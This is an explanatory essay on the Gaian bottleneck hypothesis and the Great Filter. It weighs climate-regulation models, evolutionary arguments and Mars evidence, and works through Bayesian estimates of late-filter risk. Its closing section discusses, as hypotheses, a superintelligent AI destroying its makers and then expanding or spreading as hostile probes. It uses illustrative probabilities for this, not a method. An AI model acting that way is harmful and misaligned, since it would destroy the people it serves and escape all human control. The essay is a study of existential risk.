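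The 1.45 percent success rate is not an estimate for real planets either. The rate varied greatly across the 37 variants of the model that Tyrrell tried, although both luck and feedbacks mattered in every one. His feedbacks also act quickly, typically changing the temperature by around 100 °C per thousand years. A planet with no stable temperature would usually leave the habitable range within a few thousand years, so microbes would have almost no time to evolve, whereas Chopra and Lineweaver allow them hundreds of millions of years.

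### Do biospheres become more stable with age?

In the standard version of Tyrrell's model, a planet's feedbacks stay the same throughout each run. A real biosphere changes as organisms evolve, and some researchers think it tends to become more stable.

In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018), Tim Lenton and colleagues describe a process called sequential selection. When organisms destabilise their environment, many die out and the survivors form a new arrangement. This repeats until an arrangement happens to be stable, and that one lasts. Similarly, someone who rolls a die until it shows a six will end with a six, even though the odds are the same on every roll.

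Rudy Arthur and Arwen Nicholson, who also led the ExoGaia study, added a form of memory to this process. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* explains that, in their account, each new arrangement draws on a more diverse pool of organisms than the last, so stabilising combinations become more likely. If they are right, inhabited planets should tend to become more stable over time.

Richard Boyle, an Earth system scientist, objects in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* that this explanation assumes no reset kills all life. It also assumes that greater diversity produces greater stability, which ecologists have long disputed.

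As an illustration, if every reset had a 10 percent chance of ending all life, a biosphere would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten of them. If memory halved the danger after each reset, that chance would rise to 81 percent, and more than half of all extinctions would happen at the first reset. This pattern is compatible with a Gaian bottleneck, because memory protects old biospheres but not a young one facing its first reset. However, the first reset would have to be far deadlier than this for survival to be very rare.

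We can't tell from Earth's history whether young biospheres are especially fragile. In *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025), Lenton finds it hard to say whether Earth has become more stable. Swings in the carbon isotope record have generally become smaller since the global freezes of about 720 to 635 million years ago, and background extinction rates have fallen. But fossils of large organisms are plentiful for only about the last 13 percent of life's history, a period that began billions of years after the proposed bottleneck.

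### Can life ruin its own climate?

Peter Ward, who co-developed the Rare Earth argument, proposed the Medea hypothesis in 2009. He named it after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children, because he thinks life tends to destroy the conditions it needs. Boyle accepts that there is a credible case for this, especially for complex life.

A small change to Daisyworld, the model planet inhabited only by daisies, shows how life could have this effect. Suppose white daisies, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, grow best in the cold. As they spread, the planet cools, which helps them spread further and cool it more, until it eventually becomes too cold even for them.

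Early microbes may have caused similar problems. Boris Sauterey and colleagues modelled methane-producing and methane-consuming microbes in *Co-evolution of primitive methane-cycling ecosystems and early Earth's atmosphere and climate* (2020). In their model, the non-living carbon cycle largely cancelled the methane producers' effect on the climate, but the evolution of methane consumers could trigger a global glaciation, depending on how quickly evolution proceeded. This is probably because the carbon cycle had already reduced carbon dioxide to balance the warming from methane, so removing the methane left the planet with too little of either gas.

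In this model, geology is the main process that stabilises the climate, and life causes the glaciation. But the glaciation is temporary, so the planet does not permanently lose its habitability.

In 2022, Sauterey and colleagues also modelled early Mars. In a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere, hydrogen traps more heat than methane does, so microbes that turned hydrogen into methane would have cooled the planet. The cooling could have made the surface uninhabitable and driven life deep underground. There is no evidence that such microbes existed, but the result shows that the same metabolism can affect different planets' climates differently.

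Ward's hypothesis would help explain why biospheres often fail, but it conflicts with another part of the Gaian bottleneck hypothesis. Chopra and Lineweaver predict that nearly every old planet with surface water is inhabited. If life usually makes climates worse, lifeless planets should keep their water more often than inhabited ones.

### Could natural selection produce a regulated planet?

A trait spreads by natural selection when it helps its bearers leave more offspring than their rivals. A microbe that helps cool an overheating planet benefits its rivals as much as itself, so it gains no advantage over them. For selection to act on whole planets, the planets would have to compete and reproduce.

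In 1982 the biologist Richard Dawkins pointed out that selection could have produced Gaia only in a universe with a population of biospheres, many of which had failed. Donoghue and colleagues write that critiques of this kind bordered on parody, yet Chopra and Lineweaver propose something very similar, a universe with many biospheres, nearly all of which die. But the survivors don't reproduce, so no planet inherits a successful way of regulating its climate and improves on it.

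Ford Doolittle, who criticised Gaia on evolutionary grounds in 1981, now thinks that selection may not require reproduction. In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025), he argues that selection can also act on how long things last. He gives the example of bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that keeps a culture at a constant density. A mutation that makes a cell's descendants vary in the temperature they prefer is a disadvantage while the temperature is steady. If the temperature starts to fluctuate, the more varied family of cells may outlast the others.

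Doolittle applies the same reasoning to the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), the organism from which everything now alive descends. LUCA was already a fairly complex cell, so it must have had rivals, whose descendants have all died out. LUCA's descendants may have lasted because of something they shared, such as a genetic code that let them exchange useful genes.

In their 2025 paper, Lineweaver and Chopra use a related argument for the Gaian bottleneck. They note that when a major branch of life dies out, the LUCA of the remaining branches may be a more recent organism. LUCA's traits evolved through ordinary competition, in which its rivals died out. Those traits then also had to pass a global test, since life as a whole either persisted or did not. They count the traits that passed as adaptations of the whole biosphere, and conclude that biospheres that regulate their climates in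 this way may be rare but are plausible.

The philosophers Margarida Hermida and Samir Okasha reply in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* that selection can work without reproduction but needs a population. LUCA's rivals died out before most of the traits that Gaia is supposed to explain had evolved. After that there was only one biosphere, and nobody can tell whether it survived because of its traits or by chance, just as nobody can tell from a single toss that lands heads whether a coin is biased.

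Hermida and Okasha accept that selection could act on a population of biospheres across the universe. But this would explain only why surviving biospheres tend to have stabilising traits, not how any of them acquired those traits. Similarly, a music school's entrance exam explains why its pupils play well, but not how each child learned.

Other researchers look for a population within Earth's biosphere. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* notes that the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, even though the species that carry it out have changed. Boyle and co-authors (2025) show theoretically that different versions of such cycles can compete through their effects on the climate. One version might change the climate irreversibly, so that its rivals cannot continue. But Boyle acknowledges elsewhere that the winner keeps conditions suitable for itself, which may not make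 the planet more habitable for life in general.

Some defenders of Gaia think the argument about natural selection is a distraction. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) argue that it doesn't matter whether an explanation counts as Darwinian, and that Doolittle neglects both the non-living environment and earlier modelling work. In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez argue that Earth could be an organism without being the kind of thing that evolves by natural selection, so the usual objection doesn't rule this out.

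The Gaian bottleneck hypothesis doesn't depend on Doolittle being right. It only needs chance to produce a stabilising set of microbes on a few planets. A strong tendency towards regulation would count against it, because more biospheres would survive. But if regulation is an accident, evolutionary theory gives no estimate of how often it happens, which could be in one biosphere in ten or one in ten billion.

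## Working out what an early filter does to estimates of future risk, including AI

Whether the Gaian bottleneck should make us less worried about humanity's future depends on how strong it is. A weak bottleneck could be real without fully explaining why we see no other civilizations, and the rest of the explanation might be a filter still ahead of us.

### How strong would the bottleneck have to be?

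The 1.45 percent success rate from Tyrrell's simulations is a useful test case, though it is not an estimate for real planets. At that rate, if life starts on ten billion planets, it survives on 145 million of them. For only about one of those planets to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly, the combined odds of passing all the later steps would have to be about one in 145 million.

A bottleneck of this strength accounts for less than a fifth of the filter, measured in factors of ten. Four more steps, each with a 1 percent chance of being passed, would roughly account for the rest. The usual candidates are the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and human intelligence.

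Perhaps none of these steps is hard. The argument that some are goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason why intelligent observers should take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If they usually took much less time, we should have appeared earlier. He concluded that they usually take far longer, so they are rare, and the few that do evolve tend to appear late in their star's life.

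Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there are no hard steps and that humans appeared late because Earth's environment was unsuitable for them for most of its history. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of Earth's history had passed.

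Mills and colleagues also doubt that an event must be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Complex cells acquired photosynthetic structures directly from bacteria at least twice, though biologists long thought this had happened just once, more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably not know about the second event. In other cases, the first lineage to evolve a trait may have prevented others from evolving it later.

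Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative is compatible with a Gaian bottleneck, since it describes evolution on a planet that has already stayed habitable for billions of years. But if they are right, the bottleneck has to explain much more of why we see no other civilisations. With 145 million surviving biospheres and no hard steps afterwards, nearly all of the remaining filter would lie in the future. However, oxygen might usually take longer to build up than a planet stays habitable. Civilisations would then be rare even if every evolutionary step were easy, and less of the filter would have to lie in the future.

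### What silence implies about the future

Suppose there are N wet rocky planets. Let p be the chance that one of them produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand visibly through space. A late filter means that q is very small. Each planet has a chance pq of producing a visible civilisation, so the chance that none of them does is:

(1 − pq)^N ≈ e^(−Npq)

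For example, let N be ten billion, p either 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹², and q either 0.5 or 10⁻⁸. The four combinations of p and q are equally likely before we count our own existence as evidence.

| p | q | Expected number of visible civilisations | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 5,000,000 | Almost 0% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000000001 | Almost 100% |

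The probability of a late filter starts at 50 percent. The absence of visible alien civilizations eliminates the combination in which p and q are both high, and barely changes the relative probabilities of the other three. Two of those three include a late filter, so its probability rises to about 66 percent.

If we learn that p is 10⁻¹², only the last two rows remain. Silence is almost equally likely under both, so the probability of a late filter returns to about 50 percent. If we learn instead that p is 10⁻³, a late filter is almost certain.

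An early filter therefore removes the reason for alarm that the silence gave, but it doesn't make the future any safer than other evidence suggests. If hardly any planets reach our stage, the sky would be silent whether q was high or low, so the silence is only weak evidence about q. Wilman and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of being destroyed within the next century. Someone who reached that figure by studying weapons, pandemics and AI should keep it after learning of an early filter.

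Confirming that the Gaian bottleneck exists would not be enough to remove the concern about a late filter, because p must also be low. If the bottleneck lets 1.45 percent of biospheres through and the other past steps have a combined chance of 10⁻³, we should still expect about 72,500 visible civilisations when q is 0.5. Seeing none would then be almost as strong evidence for a late filter as if there were no bottleneck.

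### Would fossils on Mars be bad news?

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that Mars turns out to be lifeless. If life started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin can't be the Great Filter. Fossils of more complex life would be worse news because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter. Microbes would still leave some hope of an early filter, since complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones on Earth.

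Chopra and Lineweaver accept that finding living microbes on Mars might be bad news, but they don't accept this for extinct microbes, because the filter could come just after life begins.

Extending the illustration tests this reply. Suppose that an emergence bottleneck, a Gaian bottleneck and no early filter are equally likely, with p at 10⁻¹² under either bottleneck and 10⁻³ without one. Given the observed silence, the probability of a late filter is about 59 percent. Discovering life on Mars that arose independently would rule out the emergence bottleneck and raise the probability of a late filter to 66 percent. If the emergence bottleneck had been the only possible early filter, the same discovery would have made a late filter almost certain.

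So the Gaian bottleneck makes the discovery of extinct microbes on Mars much less worrying, but still mildly bad news. The probability would return to 59 percent only if Martian life were twice as likely to have died out under a Gaian bottleneck as without one. Mars is so small and so far from the Sun that its surface life would probably have died out either way.

The life would also have to have started independently of life on Earth. Rocks travel between the planets, and *‘Rosetta Stone for Mars:’ Martian meteorite hints at ancient life* (Anderson, 2026) describes a 4.1-billion-year-old piece of Mars that reached Earth. If microbes also made the trip, life on the two planets could have a single origin, and we would learn little about how often life starts from finding it on both.

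Nobody has confirmed that Mars ever had life. The best candidate for evidence of past life is Cheyava Falls, a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in an ancient river channel. It has small mineral spots like those that microbes on Earth can leave when they consume organic matter, although Space Daily's *In an ancient Martian river channel, Perseverance drilled into a mudstone* (2026) notes that non-living chemistry could also explain them. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory classes the find as a potential biosignature, which its *Perseverance's SHERLOC Finds Organic Molecules in 'Bright Angel'* (2025) defines as something that might have a biological origin but needs more study.

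In June 2026, researchers reported large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and a second mudstone nearby, according to Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars*. Both living things and ordinary chemistry can produce such molecules. Inyama (2026) writes in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that only samples brought back to Earth can settle which produced these. Perseverance has since studied pale rocks at a site called Idubi. Cowing (2026) describes the rocks in *Mars Perseverance Update* as remnants of ancient water systems. They add to the evidence that Mars was once wet, which neither Bostrom nor Chopra and Lineweaver dispute.

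The same reasoning applies beyond the solar system. Finding civilisations at our own stage would be bad news because it would show that p is high, while finding civilisations that had already expanded would show that q is not tiny. Wilman and colleagues suggest that finding signs of life but no signs of technology would be evidence of a late filter, but this holds only if the step from microbes to technology is fairly easy. If complex cells hardly ever evolve, we would see the same thing even though the filter was behind us.

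### Should our own existence count as evidence?

The calculations so far leave out the fact that we exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers in our situation. In the illustration, a p of 10⁻³ gives ten million civilisations at our stage, and a p of 10⁻¹² gives an average of 0.01. SIA therefore multiplies the odds of 10⁻³ over 10⁻¹² by a billion. Since a p of 10⁻³ fits the silence only if there is a late filter, the probability of a late filter rises from 66 percent to almost 100 percent.

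Katja Grace made this argument in 2010. *Very Bad News*, Hanson's response to it, reproduces her example of three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another and before space colonisation in the third. One planet in each world gets past the filter. When the filter comes before life or before intelligence, only that planet reaches our stage, but when it comes before colonisation, all three do. Three of the five planets at our stage are therefore in the world with a late filter, so under SIA we have a 60 percent chance of being in that world. With billions of planets in each world instead of three, the chance would be far higher.

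Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end soon because we would otherwise be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. After reading Grace's argument, he wrote that he had "drastically" raised his estimate of existential risk and was more eager to improve refuges. He still thought almost all of the filter was most likely in the past, but was not willing to bet humanity's future on it.

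Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a similar result with a model of civilisations that expand between galaxies. They write γ for the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear, v for the speed of expansion and s for a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The number of civilisations that find themselves at our stage in unoccupied space is proportional to:

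γ · e^(−γqv³s)

The exponential is the share of space that nobody has yet occupied. Because γ is extremely uncertain, Olson and Ord spread their prior for γ evenly over many orders of magnitude. Averaging over γ then multiplies the probability of each value of q by 1/q. For example, if q were initially equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.005, SIA would make the lower value 99 percent likely.

They find no harmless interpretation of this. A civilisation might fail to expand because it died out or because it chose to stay at home. If these are independent obstacles that every civilisation faces, SIA makes each more likely. Finding no expanding civilisations in the sky does not change the result for q. Only successful expansion by humanity would reverse it, and that would come too late to be useful as a warning.

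The model makes one prediction that engineers could test sooner, which is that the maximum practical speed of expansion, v, is probably low. SIA also multiplies the probability of each value of v by 1/v³, because slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours. If v was equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent of the speed of light, SIA would make the slower speed 99.9 percent likely. Olson and Ord accept that evidence that very fast spacecraft are practical would also discredit the prediction of higher extinction risk. However, a thorough search that found no expanding civilisations would cancel the shift towards low speeds, so the prediction is strongest if existing surveys would have missed most such civilisations.

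Once we know p, SIA does not change the estimate of q. The number of civilisations at our stage is then the same for every value of q, so our existence is no longer evidence for a low q. In the illustration, learning that p is 10⁻¹² returns the probability of a late filter to 50 percent, as it did without SIA.

But SIA makes it very hard to become convinced that p is so low. After updating on the silence, the odds against such a low p are about 450 million to one, and a telescope survey is unlikely to be reliable enough to overcome them. Evidence for a Gaian bottleneck would also leave the other past steps uncertain, and SIA would favour the hypothesis that they were easy. Anyone who finds it absurd to dismiss good astronomical evidence in this way has a reason to doubt SIA.

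The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers in a chosen class who actually exist. The result depends on the class. If the class includes only civilisations at our stage, and the universe is big enough to contain some whatever p is, SSA gives the same answers as the original illustration.

If the class also includes everyone who lives after expansion, the doomsday argument applies again. Suppose the universe contains many civilisations, and each one that expands eventually has a million times as many members as it had before. Only about one observer in 500,000 lives before expansion if q is 0.5, but nearly all do if q is 10⁻⁸. The fact that we live before expansion would then favour a late filter by about 500,000 to one, even if we knew p exactly. An early filter therefore removes the reason for alarm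 under SIA, but not under this version of SSA.

### AI and the late filter

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI could be the late filter. As Wilman and colleagues summarise his argument, AI is developing much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will probably build a superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. If the AI destroys its makers, technological civilisations might last only 100 to 200 years. Even with optimistic assumptions about everything else, only one or two civilisations in the galaxy would then be using radio at any given time.

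This would explain why we hear no radio signals, but the Great Filter also has to explain why nobody has spread through the galaxy. Garrett's figures imply that a new civilisation appears about once a century, which would make 100 million over ten billion years. If even one had produced an AI that expanded visibly through space, we should see the result.

Grace made a similar objection in 2010. An AI powerful enough to take over its planet would probably have uses for the resources of other star systems, and its activity would be at least as visible as its makers'. An AI that kills its makers and then expands therefore can't explain the silence. To be the late filter, AI would have to destroy nearly every civilisation and then nearly always stop working or remain in its own star system.

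Bostrom includes a superintelligence with destructive goals in his list of existential risks, but he points out that a serious risk to humanity is a plausible Great Filter only if it would also stop virtually every other civilisation. AI could therefore be a poor explanation for why we have detected no other civilisations and still be dangerous to humanity.

In the "deadly probes" scenario, AI could spread without our noticing, as stealthy self-replicating machines that destroy young civilisations throughout the galaxy. Wilman and colleagues note that this is consistent with the evidence. An early filter would make it less likely, because there would have been few earlier civilisations to build the probes. Wilman and colleagues consider the implications of Garrett's work for the Great Filter unclear, partly because nobody knows whether a superintelligence would threaten its own survival as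 well as its makers'.

The link between the silence and AI risk is complicated because q covers any visible expansion from Earth, including expansion by a hostile AI. Suppose that without a late filter, there is a 30 percent chance that humanity expands, a 20 percent chance that a hostile AI destroys humanity and expands, a 30 percent chance of extinction without expansion, and a 20 percent chance that humanity survives but stays at home. With a late filter, expansion almost never happens, so suppose the chance of extinction is 60 percent and the chance of staying at home is 40 percent. Combined with the earlier illustration, these invented figures show how the estimates change.

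| Outcome | Before considering the silence | After silence | After also learning that p is 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity expands | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Hostile AI destroys humanity and expands | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Extinction without expansion | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Humanity survives but stays at home | 30% | 33% | 30% |

Confirming the early filter lowers the estimated risk of quiet extinction but raises that of a hostile AI that expands, so the total chance of extinction falls only from 57 to 55 percent. Under SIA, the silence would have reduced the chance of a hostile AI expanding almost to zero, so confirming the filter would raise it much more, back to 10 percent.
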